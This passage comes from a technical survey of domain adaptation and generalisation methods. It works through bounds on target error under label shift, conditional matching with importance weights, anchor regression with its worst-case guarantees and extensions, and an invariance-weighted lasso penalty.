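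A more direct argument gives a much larger figure. If the features have the same distribution in both environments, the classifier predicts "positive" at the same rate $p$ in each. When the true rate is $r$, the classifier must be wrong at least $|p-r|$ of the time. With true rates of 0.3 and 0.7, the two errors add up to at least $|p-0.3|+|p-0.7|$, which is never below 0.4. If the source error is zero, the target error is therefore at least 0.4.

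| Positive rates | Bound of Zhao and colleagues | Direct bound |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 0.004 | 0.1 |
| 30% and 70% | 0.059 | 0.4 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.265 | 0.8 |
| 0% and 100% | 0.5 | 1 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the step where the proof replaces a divergence with an error. For example, if a classifier predicts "positive" half the time in both environments and the true rate in one of them is 30%, the divergence between the two rates is only 0.03 bits, but the classifier's error there is at least 0.2. For small differences in rates, the divergence grows with the square of the difference, while the minimum error grows in proportion to it. The triangle inequality weakens the bound very little in this example. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest, and their proof includes the inequality that the direct argument uses.

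The direct argument also applies to partial matching. If the total variation distance between the two feature distributions is $t$, the predicted positive rates differ by at most $t$, so the joint error must be at least $0.4-t$. A model can therefore have zero error only if $t$ is at least 0.4. Below that, any reduction in $t$ raises the lower bound on the error by the same amount.

### How much label information survives

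*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, a later paper led by Zhao, measures the conflict in bits. The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label $Y$, and the mutual information $I(Y;Z)$ is how much knowing the features $Z$ reduces it. The paper plots each representation on an "information plane", with $I(Y;Z)$ on the horizontal axis and $I(A;Z)$ on the vertical axis, where $A$ is the environment. The ideal representation has all the label information and no environment information, so it is in the bottom right corner.

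The main analysis assumes that the input determines both the label and the environment, so any loss of information comes from the representation. With two labels and two environments, the most label information that a perfectly matched representation can keep is

$$\max_{I(A;Z)=0} I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - \Delta\, H(A),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the positive rates. If the environments in the example are equally large, half of all examples are positive, so $H(Y)$ and $H(A)$ are both 1 bit. With $\Delta=0.4$, at most 0.6 bits survive.

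The following feature has the same distribution in both environments. In the environment with 30% positives, each positive example gets a random number between 0 and 0.3, and each negative one gets a number between 0.3 and 1. In the other environment, with 70% positives, positives get a number between 0 and 0.7 and negatives get one between 0.7 and 1. The numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both environments. Every example below 0.3 is positive, and every example above 0.7 is negative. Between 0.3 and 0.7, an example is positive only if it comes from the second environment, which can't be determined from the number.

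This middle band contains 40% of the examples, and the feature carries no information about their labels. Any prediction in the band is wrong in exactly one environment, so the joint error of 0.4 is also achievable. No matched feature can do better, because even given the feature's value, the label must depend on the environment in at least 40% of cases.

An extractor could assign these numbers only if it already recognised the label and the environment. The theorem therefore describes the best representation that exists, but training may produce a much worse one.

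A representation that keeps the full bit of label information, such as the label itself, must carry some information about the environment, but only 0.119 bits. Removing those 0.119 bits also removes 0.4 bits of label information. A model can reach any point on the line between these two representations by choosing between them at random and recording the choice. Choosing each half the time keeps 0.8 bits about the label and 0.059 about the environment. Better compromises may exist, because the paper identifies only part of the achievable region for classification.

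The factor $H(A)$ makes the average loss smaller when one environment is much larger than the other. If the larger one supplies 90% of the data, the loss falls from 0.4 bits to 0.19. But the classifier with the lowest average error always predicts the large environment's label in the middle band, so its error in the small environment is 0.4, even though its average error is only 0.04. To minimize the error in the worst environment, a classifier must split the mistakes evenly, with an error of 0.2 in each environment, regardless of their sizes.

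The paper also reports measurements of trained representations on Adult, a census dataset, with income above $50,000 as the label and gender in place of the environment. The positive rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. An ordinary neural network kept 0.216 bits about income and 0.092 about gender, while an adversarially trained one kept 0.202 and 0.068. Adversarial training therefore removed 0.024 bits about gender but also lost 0.014 about income. Both networks were far below the theoretical maximum for a perfectly matched feature, which was 0.628 bits about income. Part of this gap probably arises because the maximum assumes that the inputs determine income, which a few census variables can't do.

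### The frontier for regression

When the label and the environment are both numbers, such as a house price and a year, the paper measures information by the share of variance that the features explain. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the label and the environment. Features that explain none of the variance in the environment can explain at most $1-\rho^2$ of the variance in the label. Features that explain all of the variance in the label must explain at least $\rho^2$ of the variance in the environment.

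Between these extremes the paper derives the whole frontier. If the features may explain a share $\alpha \le \rho^2$ of the variance in the environment variable, they can explain at most the following share of the variance in the label, written here in an equivalent form for positive $\rho$:

$$\Big(\rho\sqrt{\alpha}+\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(1-\alpha)}\Big)^2.$$

This is an upper bound in general, and the paper proves that Gaussian features achieve it. With $\rho=0.4$, the share is 84% at $\alpha=0$, 90.6% at $\alpha=0.01$, 95.6% at $\alpha=0.04$ and 100% at $\alpha=0.16$. Allowing the features to explain 1% of the variance in the environment variable therefore recovers about two fifths of what exact invariance discards. The frontier is steepest at zero because it depends on the square root of $\alpha$, so the share falls fastest as the last trace of the environment is removed.

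### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Zhao and colleagues tested whether matching feature distributions harms digit recognition. They trained DANN on pairs of datasets from MNIST, USPS (postal digits) and SVHN (house numbers from street photographs), which differ in label proportions. They converted all the images to 16-by-16-pixel greyscale so that one small network could process them.

In all four plotted pairs, target accuracy rose rapidly within the first 10 iterations, then declined gradually while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. One would expect this pattern if early matching removes harmless differences in style and later matching forces the predicted label proportions together.

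The curves don't establish that explanation, because accuracy would also fall, even with equal label proportions, if training gradually paired the wrong digits with each other, as in the example with uniform inputs. Stopping at the peak would avoid the decline, but finding the peak requires target labels.

### Matching within each label

An experiment that corrects only the label proportions can separate the two explanations. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues ran such an experiment in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) while testing a remedy. They propose that features should have the same distribution in source and target within each label, a condition they call generalised label shift. This condition amounts to zero variation, as Ye and colleagues use the term in their bounds.

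This condition does not conflict with accuracy the way pooled matching does. The label itself satisfies it, so features can keep the full bit of label information in the 30% and 70% example. If the condition holds, the joint error (the sum of the source and target errors) is at most twice the source error on the label that the classifier predicts worst. For example, if a classifier gets at most 5% of each label wrong in the source, its joint error is at most 10%, whatever the target's label proportions.

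Without target labels, a learner cannot match within each label directly. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead weight the source examples so that their label proportions equal the target's, and train the discriminator on the weighted data. Each example with label $y$ has the weight

$$w_y = \frac{P_T(Y=y)}{P_S(Y=y)}.$$

If 30% of source examples and 70% of target examples are positive, a positive source example has weight 2.33 and a negative one 0.43.

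The target's label proportions are unknown, but we can estimate the weights from the classifier's mistakes on the source and its predictions on the target. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of each class correctly. On the target it will then predict "positive" for $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=66\%$ of examples, which understates the true rate of 70%. Let $C$ be the matrix whose entries are the fractions of source examples with each combination of predicted and true label, and let $\mu$ be the proportions of the predictions on the target. Solving $Cw=\mu$ recovers the weights 2.33 and 0.43.

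This calculation requires that every target label also occurs in the source and that $C$ is invertible. It also assumes that the feature distributions already match within each label, which is what training is supposed to achieve. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore start with equal weights and update them after each pass through the data, but they cannot guarantee that the weights converge to the true ones.

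Even with the correct weights, matching the weighted feature distributions may not match the feature distributions within each label. They prove that it does if each label occupies its own region of the feature space and this region is the same in both environments. The example with uniform inputs violates this condition. Its labels are equally common in both environments, so all the weights are 1 and reweighting changes nothing.

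To create large differences in label proportions, Tachet des Combes and colleagues kept only 30% of the source examples for half of the classes. On digits, DANN then reached 83.2% accuracy on the target. Applying the true weights only to the classifier's loss raised this to 84.5%, but applying them only to the discriminator's loss raised it to 94.4%. Because the second change affected only what the features were matched to, its large gain is good evidence that the mismatch in proportions caused most of the drop in accuracy. Using estimated weights in both losses raised accuracy by 9.3 points over DANN.

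These figures are the best test accuracies during training, so they overstate how well every method would do in practice. They also suggest that DANN's features were not perfectly matched when its test accuracy peaked. If all ten digits are equally common before the reduction, the source and target label proportions differ by a total variation distance of 0.27. A classifier with perfectly matched features and no source errors would then have a target error of at least 27%, but DANN's was 16.8%.

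On a similarly altered version of Office-Home, DANN scored 51.8%, barely above the 51.3% of a network without adaptation. Estimated weights raised DANN's score to 57.6%, and true weights raised it to 60.9%.

Estimating the weights requires unlabelled examples from the target environment, which are not available if that environment is unseen. With several labelled training environments, a learner can count the labels in each environment and match the features within each label across environments. Whether the features also match in a new environment depends on an assumption such as the one expressed by the expansion function.

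### Losses that remain when label proportions are equal

Equal label proportions remove the cost calculated above, but matching can still discard information when some environments have clearer data than others. The theorem in *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* that features invariant across environments raise the training error describes this case. It assumes that the joint distribution of features and label is the same in all $M$ training environments, which already forces the label proportions to be equal. The lowest achievable cross-entropy, summed over these environments, then exceeds the lowest achievable with the original inputs by at least

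$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} \Big( I(X_i;Y) - \min_j I(X_j;Y) \Big),$$

where $X_i$ is the input in environment $i$.

Invariant features must carry the same amount of label information in every environment, so they cannot carry more than the least informative environment's inputs do. Suppose photographs from a sharp camera contain 0.9 bits about the label and those from a blurred one contain 0.5 bits. Invariant features can keep at most 0.5 bits for either camera, so they lose at least 0.4 bits of what the sharp camera's photographs contain. If photographs from both cameras are equally informative, the theorem gives a minimum loss of zero.

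The proof assumes that a single predictor on the original inputs is optimal in every training environment. This is reasonable if the environment can be determined from the input, or if the input has the same relation to the label in every environment. If the relation reverses between two environments and the environment can't be determined from the input, no single predictor is optimal in both, and the inequality doesn't follow from the proof.

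*Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization* (2021) argued that adding environment-specific features related to the label improves on using invariant features alone. The newer paper extends this claim to unseen environments with a second theorem. If a network computes invariant features $Z$ from an earlier layer $Q$, the lowest possible target error is higher with $Z$ than with $Q$ by at least $I_T(Q;Y|Z)$, the information about target labels that $Q$ has and $Z$ lacks.

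However, predictors chosen with knowledge of the target achieve both of these best errors. A model trained in other environments may still do better without the extra information, as it does without $U$ at $a=-1$ in the two-feature example.

Pooled matching can also preserve the wrong feature. In *On Learning Domain-Invariant Representations for Transfer Learning with Multiple Sources*, Phung, Le and colleagues extended the lower bound on joint error to several source environments and any number of labels. They also trained networks adversarially on coloured digits, in environments where colour agreed with the label between 60% and 100% of the time. In a new environment where colour agreed with the label 70% of the time, moderate matching improved accuracy, but very strong matching reduced it. In one where colour agreed with the label only 5% of the time, accuracy was highest without matching,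 though still worse than guessing.

A likely explanation is that the discriminator can identify the environment only from shape and colour together, because how often they agree varies between environments. If the two classes are equally common, so are the two colours, however often they match the label, so colour alone does not reveal the environment. A network can therefore keep the discriminator from identifying the environment by dropping either feature, and where colour is the better predictor in training, the label loss favours dropping shape.

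One way to limit the loss of label information is to require that the features still allow a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct the input. Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off between reconstruction loss and feature alignment for domain generalization*, minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{label}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{discrepancy}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{reconstruction}.$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two added terms. The justification is that a nearly invertible representation loses little information about any label, including labels in an unseen environment. Nguyen and colleagues show that the information the features carry about the label in the unseen environment is at least the larger of two quantities. One is the information the features carry in a training environment, minus an amount that grows with the discrepancy. The other is the information in the original input, minus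 an amount that grows with the reconstruction loss.

Their theorem does not imply their conclusion that no representation can minimise both discrepancy and reconstruction loss. The similar theorem of Lyu and colleagues on classification loss has the same limitation. If the environments are identical, for example, keeping the entire input makes both discrepancy and reconstruction loss zero. When the inputs reveal the environment, however, perfect reconstruction rules out perfect matching.

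They tested the idea on a ten-class version of the coloured digits, where each digit has its own colour and the association is weaker in the test data. Adding the reconstruction term raised accuracy from 61.5% to 71.0% for IRM, and from 85.7% to 87.1% for the strongest of the four methods. But for three of the four methods, the accuracies without the term came from another paper, so differences in implementation may account for some of the gains.

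On the standard two-class version, the changes ranged from −0.3 to +0.5 points, and every method stayed near 52%. A reconstruction term encourages the network to keep colour as well as shape, so it does not favour the stable feature.

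## Anchor regression and shifts of known maximum size

The penalty weights in the earlier sections have no natural scale, so a modeller who sets the V-REx weight to 100 can't tell how large a change between environments the trained model will withstand. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) solves this problem for linear regression. Its penalty weight $\gamma$ determines a maximum shift size, and the fitted model has the lowest possible worst-case error over shifts up to that size.

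### Splitting the residual

The method requires an anchor $A$, a variable that may affect the other variables but is not affected by them. It can be a number, such as the year, or a set of indicators for the hospital each example came from. The model uses the anchor only in training, not to make predictions.

Let $r = Y - X^\top b$ be the residual, the part of the label $Y$ that the prediction $X^\top b$ misses. Anchor regression splits $r$ into $P_A r$, its best linear prediction from $A$, and the remainder. It then chooses the coefficients $b$ that minimise

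$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - P_A r)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A r)^2\big].$$

The two parts are uncorrelated, so their squares add up to the ordinary squared error when $\gamma = 1$, and the method reduces to least squares. With $\gamma = 0$, the coefficients on $X$ are the same as in a least-squares regression of $Y$ on both $X$ and $A$. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the method makes the part of the residual explained by the anchor as small as possible, and its limit is the instrumental variables estimator. Economists use this estimator to measure causal effects when hidden variables influence both $X$ and $Y$. It relies only on the variation in $X$ that comes from $A$.

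The limit equals the causal effect if the anchor influences $Y$ only through $X$ and is unrelated to the hidden variables. Anchor regression's guarantee holds without these conditions, but the limit may then not be causal. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which the environment serves as the anchor and the coefficients don't approach the causal ones.

When the anchor is a set of environment indicators, $P_A r$ is the average residual in each environment. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, writes the objective for this case as

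$$\sum_e w_e\,\sigma_e^2(b) + \gamma \sum_e w_e\,\mu_e(b)^2,$$

where $w_e$ is the share of examples from environment $e$, and $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the mean and variance of the residual there. Invariance here means that the average residual is zero in every environment. Anchor regression penalises only the means, so unlike V-REx it does not penalise a stable feature for noisier labels in one environment.

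### The worst-case guarantee

The theorem assumes that the predictors $X$, the label $Y$ and any hidden variables $H$ follow a linear system:

$$\begin{pmatrix} X\\ Y\\ H\end{pmatrix} = B\begin{pmatrix} X\\ Y\\ H\end{pmatrix} + \varepsilon + MA.$$

The matrix $B$ contains the variables' effects on one another, $M$ contains the anchor's effects on them, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. All variables have mean zero and finite variance, the noise is independent of the anchor, and the system has a unique solution. In a new environment, a shift $v$ replaces $MA$, while $B$ and the distribution of the noise stay the same.

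Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for every $b$, the anchor regression objective equals the largest expected squared error over a set of shifts $C^\gamma$. A shift $v$ belongs to this set if, for every list of weights $u$,

$$(u^\top v)^2 \le \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u^\top M A)^2\big].$$

With a single anchor, anchor regression protects against shifts in the same direction as those in training, up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times their standard deviation. Setting $\gamma = 9$ therefore protects against shifts of up to three standard deviations.

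The proof uses the linearity of the system, which makes the residual a weighted sum $u^\top(\varepsilon + MA)$, with weights $u$ that depend on $b$. The anchor explains $u^\top MA$, and $u^\top\varepsilon$ remains. When $v$ replaces $MA$, the expected squared error becomes $\mathbb{E}[(u^\top\varepsilon)^2] + (u^\top v)^2$. The largest value of the second term over $C^\gamma$ is $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[(u^\top MA)^2]$, which is the penalty.

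This result is an equality with no unknown constants, unlike the bounds of Ye and colleagues, although those bounds don't need a linear model. Londschien shows that the equality still holds if the noise is merely uncorrelated with the anchor, so noise levels may differ between environments. The guarantee then applies to the average noise level, and the error in an unusually noisy environment can be higher.

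### A worked example

Suppose that

$$X = A + H, \qquad Y = X + H + \text{noise},$$

where $A$, the hidden variable $H$ and the noise are independent, with mean zero and variance 1 in training. The causal effect of $X$ on $Y$ is 1. But $X$ also contains information about $H$, which raises $Y$ further, so a slope above 1 predicts better in training.

The residual is $(1-b)A + (2-b)H + \text{noise}$. Anchor regression therefore minimises

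$$(2-b)^2 + 1 + \gamma(1-b)^2,$$

which gives

$$b = \frac{2+\gamma}{1+\gamma} = 1 + \frac{1}{1+\gamma}.$$

If the anchor's variance in a new environment is $s$, the expected squared error is $(2-b)^2 + 1 + s(1-b)^2$. This is the training objective with $s$ in place of $\gamma$, so setting $\gamma = s$ minimizes this error.

| $\gamma$ | Slope $b$ | Error, anchor variance 0 | Error, anchor variance 1 | Error, anchor variance 10 |
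|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 11.00 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.91 |
| Infinity (causal effect) | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The extra slope $1/(1+\gamma)$ is the share of the variance in $X$ that would come from $H$ if the anchor had variance $\gamma$. As the anchor varies more, $X$ predicts $H$ less well, and the best slope falls towards the causal effect. A stronger penalty thus discards the information that $X$ carries about $H$ but keeps $X$ as a predictor, whereas some other penalties remove whole variables.

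The causal slope has the same error in every environment, but least squares has a lower error until the anchor variance exceeds 3. In general, anchor regression with weight $\gamma$ has a lower error than the causal slope up to an anchor variance of $2\gamma+1$, which is 21 for $\gamma = 10$. The causal slope is therefore the best choice only if shifts can be arbitrarily large.

The optimal predictor can differ between environments even when the average residuals are equal. When $A$ is known, the best prediction in the example is $2X - A$, which changes with the environment and has an error of 1. A modeller who could observe the anchor in the new environment would therefore have a lower error than any in the table for an anchor variance of 1 or 10.

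### Choosing gamma

A modeller who knows how large future shifts may be can set $\gamma$ directly. In the example, underestimating the shifts adds more error than overestimating them. Using $\gamma = 1$ when the anchor variance is 10 adds 1.84 to the lowest achievable error, while using $\gamma = 10$ when the variance is 1 adds 0.33.

For Gaussian data, $\gamma$ also corresponds to a quantile. The expected squared error varies with the anchor, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that anchor regression minimises the quantile of this error that corresponds to $\gamma$. Least squares minimises the 68% quantile, $\gamma = 2.71$ the 90% quantile and $\gamma = 3.84$ the 95% quantile.

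For real data, which are rarely Gaussian, they suggest holding out all the examples for some values of the anchor and choosing the $\gamma$ that minimises the desired quantile of the errors on those examples, rather than relying on this correspondence. They tested the method on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., predicting rentals from the weather and treating each day as an environment. On held-out days, a $\gamma$ of about 2 minimised the 90% quantile of the daily error, reducing it by 10% compared with least squares. For the 5% quantile, the best $\gamma$ was about 0.35. The 10% gain is somewhat optimistic because it was measured on the same days used to choose $\gamma$.

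The doctoral thesis *Causality and Generalizability* (Jakobsen, 2021) connects anchor regression to K-class estimators, which econometricians have studied since the 1950s. It also proposes PULSE, which sets the weight with a statistical test. PULSE picks the coefficients with the lowest squared error among those for which the test does not reject zero correlation between anchor and residual. This avoids guessing the size of future shifts, but the resulting weight depends on the strength of the evidence in the training data and need not match the shifts that the model will face.

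Small samples also limit the weight. The mean residual estimated from an environment's $n$ examples will differ from zero even if the true mean is zero, and the penalty counts this sampling noise as a shift. Londschien finds that when environments are equally large, the effective $\gamma$ cannot exceed $n$, however high the modeller sets the nominal $\gamma$. With 10 examples per environment, a nominal $\gamma$ of 10 gives an effective $\gamma$ of about 5.

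### Results from intensive care

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest application so far, using records of 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases in the United States, Europe and China. One task was to predict the logarithm of a patient's creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. The team trained on six core databases, leaving out each one in turn to test on it. They used the other three, which differed most from the core, only for testing.

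Linear anchor regression with $\gamma$ above 1 lowered the squared error by about 1% to 3% in three databases. Anchor boosting, a version built from decision trees, lowered it by about 1% in four databases and about 3% in a Chinese children's hospital.

To judge whether such small gains matter, Londschien and colleagues calculated how many local patients a model trained only on the new database would need to reach the same error. In several databases, matching the best anchor model took about twice as many local patients as matching the model without the penalty. For the children's hospital, however, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the anchor models, so collecting a little local data would have helped more there than any choice of $\gamma$.

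These gains assume a well-chosen $\gamma$. Choosing $\gamma$ by leaving out one core database at a time and minimising the average error usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the three most unusual databases. This weakness is predictable, because the procedure accounts only for differences among the core databases.

Choosing $\gamma$ from prior knowledge of shift sizes instead would have been difficult. When the researchers increased the ordinary penalty on large coefficients tenfold, the best $\gamma$ for the linear model fell by a factor of about ten, and the theorem does not explain why. Patients were also harder to predict in some databases than in others, so the largest errors did not always occur where the shifts were largest.

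Using diagnosis codes as anchors improved predictions for some databases, even though the codes are not valid anchors under the method's assumptions. Hospitals usually assign them at the end of a stay, so they depend on the patient's course.

### Shifts that training did not contain

The guarantee covers only the directions in which the anchor moved the training data. In the worked example, the anchor acts on $X$, so the guarantee does not cover shifts in $H$. If $H$ shifts by $\sqrt{10}$ in a new environment while the anchor variance stays at 1, the shift adds $10(2-b)^2$ to the squared error.

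| $\gamma$ | Error after the shift in $H$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 (least squares) | 4.0 |
| 10 | 10.1 |
| Infinity (causal effect) | 12.0 |

The ranking is now almost the reverse of the ranking for an anchor variance of 10. Protecting the model against shifts in $X$ has made it more vulnerable to shifts in $H$, and the modeller could not detect this from the training data.

If a second anchor with variance 1 had moved $H$ in training, the penalty would have covered both directions and the slope would be $(2+3\gamma)/(1+2\gamma)$, which approaches 1.5 as $\gamma$ grows. No slope removes the effects of both anchors, so the worst-case error keeps rising with the size of the shifts.

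*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) analyses shifts that combine seen and unseen directions. For these shifts, the worst-case error of anchor regression is its usual objective plus a term proportional to the allowed squared size of the unseen shifts. Anchor regression is optimal as that size approaches zero. Above a certain threshold, its worst-case error is much higher than the best achievable, whatever the value of $\gamma$.

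Training data can also contain shifts in a direction that are too weak to be useful. In a simulation in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026), the label affects an unstable variable $X_2$, and the anchor adds $-0.3$, 0 or 0.3 to it. These shifts have a variance of 0.06, so protecting against a shift in $X_2$ with a variance of 1 requires a $\gamma$ of about 17. Even with the $\gamma$ that minimized worst-case test error, anchor regression's coefficients were much further from the causal ones than those of the paper's own estimators.

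The theorem does not cover changes in the strength of a relationship, because they alter $B$. In the example with features $S$ and $U$ from the first section, the coefficient $a$ differs between environments, but the label and both features average zero in every environment. The average residual is therefore zero for any weights, and every positive $\gamma$ gives the least-squares solution. The same is true of the two-number version of Coloured MNIST, so anchor regression would not reduce the model's reliance on colour.

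### Other outcomes, rare shifts and dimension reduction

Squared error is unsuitable for ordered categories and for censored outcomes, where the data give only a limit, such as "more than \$50,000". *Distributional Anchor Regression* (Kook, Sick and Bühlmann, 2022) replaces it with the negative log-likelihood, which is larger when the observed outcome is less probable under the model. It also uses a more general residual, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to an added intercept.

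This generalisation loses part of the guarantee, because the worst-case equality no longer holds. With an unlimited penalty, the average of the new residual stays the same under any change in the anchor if that average depends linearly on the anchor, but the rest of the residual's distribution may change.

Kook and colleagues tested the method on house prices in 506 Boston census tracts, leaving out one town or district at a time. A moderate penalty improved predictions for the three hardest districts, Beacon Hill, Back Bay and the North End, but made them worse for most of the others. One would expect this trade-off from the linear theory.

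Another extension addresses shifts that are large but rare. Ordinary anchor regression averages the squared mean residuals over environments, so a rare shift has little influence unless $\gamma$ is large. But a large $\gamma$ adds protection in every direction. Londschien replaces this average with an average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of environments. In one example, 90% of the data have shifts of size 1 in one direction and 10% have shifts of size 3 in another. Ordinary anchor regression needs $\gamma = 10$ to cover the rare shifts, while the new version covers them with $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$.

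He also trained models on about six million New York taxi trips from July 2019, with 261 pickup zones as environments, and tested them on trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. Lowering $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ together reduced the error in the worst tenth of zones while leaving the average error about the same. However, the new version gives a noisier estimate, and it has no advantage to offset that noise when shifts follow a Gaussian or similar elliptical distribution.

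*Anchor PCA* (Seiter, Fries and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to unlabelled data. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises many measurements in $k$ weighted sums that retain as much of the variance as possible. Anchor PCA subtracts a penalty when the directions of these sums differ from the $k$ leading directions in each environment. A larger penalty favours directions that matter in every environment over those with very high variance in only a few.

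One test used 13,910 recordings from 16 gas sensors whose responses drifted over time, with 128 features summarised in 20 weighted sums. The methods were fitted to the first six batches of recordings and tested on the last four.

| Method | Variance retained, training batches | Variance retained, later batches | Accuracy in identifying the gas, later batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on pooled data | 98.1% | 75.5% | 68.6% |
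| Anchor PCA, penalty chosen by leaving out training batches | 93.4% | 87.1% | 74.6% |
| Anchor PCA, unlimited penalty | 92.8% | 87.3% | 75.6% |

Anchor PCA retained about five points less variance in the training batches but nearly twelve points more in the later ones. With the chosen penalty, it retained more variance in later batches than pooled PCA in 14 of 18 combinations of training period and number of sums, and with the unlimited penalty it did so in 16.

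Seiter and colleagues also prove a worst-case guarantee for shifts that add variance along each environment's own leading directions, up to a limit set by the penalty weight. The guarantee does not cover changes in the mean, losses of variance or rotations of those directions, so it may not apply to the sensor drift in their experiment.

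## A penalty that removes variables by how much they vary

Anchor regression does not penalise a change in the strength of a relationship if the average residuals stay at zero. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a linear method that does. The more the predictions based on a variable differ between environments, the more the method shrinks that variable's coefficient. A variable whose coefficient reaches zero drops out of the model.

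### The weights and the budget

With $d$ input variables, the method chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e}\mathbb{E}\big[(Y^e-\beta^\top X^e)^2\big]+\gamma\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_k(j)\,|\beta_j|.$$

The first term is the squared error averaged over the training environments, so $\gamma=0$ gives pooled least squares. The second is a lasso penalty with a separate weight for each variable, and it can set coefficients to exactly zero.

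To find the weight of variable $j$, take a set $S$ of variables that includes it. Fit one least-squares model to each environment ($\beta^{e,S}$) and one to the pooled data ($\beta^{S}$), and measure how far their predictions differ. The weight is the smallest such difference over all sets of at most $k$ variables:

$$w_k(j)=\min_{S\ni j,\ |S|\le k}\sqrt{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((\beta^{e,S}-\beta^{S})^\top X^e\big)^2\Big]}.$$

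It is an upper bound on the smallest variation that any set including the variable can achieve, and it cannot increase as $k$ rises.

The number $k$ limits how much computation is used. With 100 variables, there are 100 sets to check for $k=1$, 5,050 for $k=2$ and 166,750 for $k=3$. A larger $k$ matters when variables are invariant only together. Suppose $Y=X_1+X_2+\text{noise}$, both inputs have variance 1, and their correlation is 0 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in the first environment and 1.5 in the second, because $X_1$ partly stands in for $X_2$. For $k=1$, each variable has a weight of 0.25, and a $\gamma$ of 10 would remove both. For $k=2$, both weights are zero, because regressing $Y$ on the two variables together gives coefficients of 1 and 1 in both environments.

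### Which variables leave first

If the variables are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the weights are fixed, the penalty shrinks each coefficient separately. It reduces a pooled coefficient $b_j>0$ to $b_j-\gamma w_j/2$, until the coefficient reaches zero at $\gamma=2b_j/w_j$.

In an example with invented numbers, three variables have coefficients 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 and penalty weights 0, 0.5 and 0.05. The second variable is the most predictive, but the penalty removes it earliest, at $\gamma=3.2$. The third is the least predictive and stays until $\gamma=8$. The first does not vary across environments, so its coefficient is the same for every $\gamma$. Removing the second variable adds 0.64 to the training error, while removing the third adds 0.04.

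Like anchor regression, the method has a worst-case interpretation. Gu and colleagues prove that it minimises the largest squared error, measured relative to always predicting zero, over a set of possible distributions. Within this set, the covariance between variable $j$ and the label may differ from its pooled value by up to $\gamma w_j/2$, while the covariances among the inputs stay fixed. In the illustration, the method drops a variable as soon as the range allowed for this covariance includes zero. The method therefore assumes that relationships that varied more in training may vary proportionally more later, much as a linear expansion function does.

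When the variables are correlated, removing one changes the coefficients of the others. In an example from Gu and colleagues, $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$ and $X_3$. In the first environment, $X_2$ and $X_3$ each equal $\frac23Y$ plus noise. In the second, $X_2$ equals $\frac12Y$ plus noise and $X_3$ equals $\frac14Y$ plus noise. The table follows from these equations with $k=1$. The last column gives the error in a new environment where $X_2$ and $X_3$ are pure noise with variance 1.

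| $\gamma$ | Coefficients of $X_1$, $X_2$, $X_3$ | Training error | Error in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43, 0.75, 0.29 | 0.43 | 1.98 |
| 4 | 0.78, 0.38, 0 | 0.65 | 1.19 |
| 7 or more | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The penalty removes $X_3$, which varies more than $X_2$, at a strength of about 1.1, and removes $X_2$ at 7. The intermediate model loses less than half as much training accuracy as the causal model and avoids most of the drop in performance in the new environment.

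### When dropping the background helps

Gu and colleagues motivate this compromise with the familiar example of classifying pictures of cows and camels. In their version, the background matches the animal in 95% of pictures in one training environment and 70% in the other. An invariant model ignores the background because its reliability varies between environments. This helps if the background matches less than half the time in a new environment, since it would then mislead more often than not. If it matches more than half the time, it is still useful evidence, and ignoring it can reduce accuracy.

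Above the 50% threshold, the background points toward the correct animal more often than not, but a model that relies on it too heavily can still do worse than one that ignores it. Suppose the background is the only variable, and both it and the animal are coded as plus or minus 1. The background's coefficient is 0.9 in the first environment, 0.4 in the second and 0.65 in the pooled data. A model with the pooled coefficient has a lower squared error than one that always predicts zero only if the background matches the animal more than 66% of the time. At $\gamma=2.6$, the coefficient is half as large and the break-even point falls to 58%. At $\gamma=5.2$, the coefficient reaches zero.

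### Why finding an invariant set is hard

One could search for a set of variables whose best linear coefficients are identical in every environment, instead of shrinking coefficients gradually. Gu and colleagues prove that even deciding whether such a set exists, excluding sets whose coefficients are all zero, is NP-hard with only two environments. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP).

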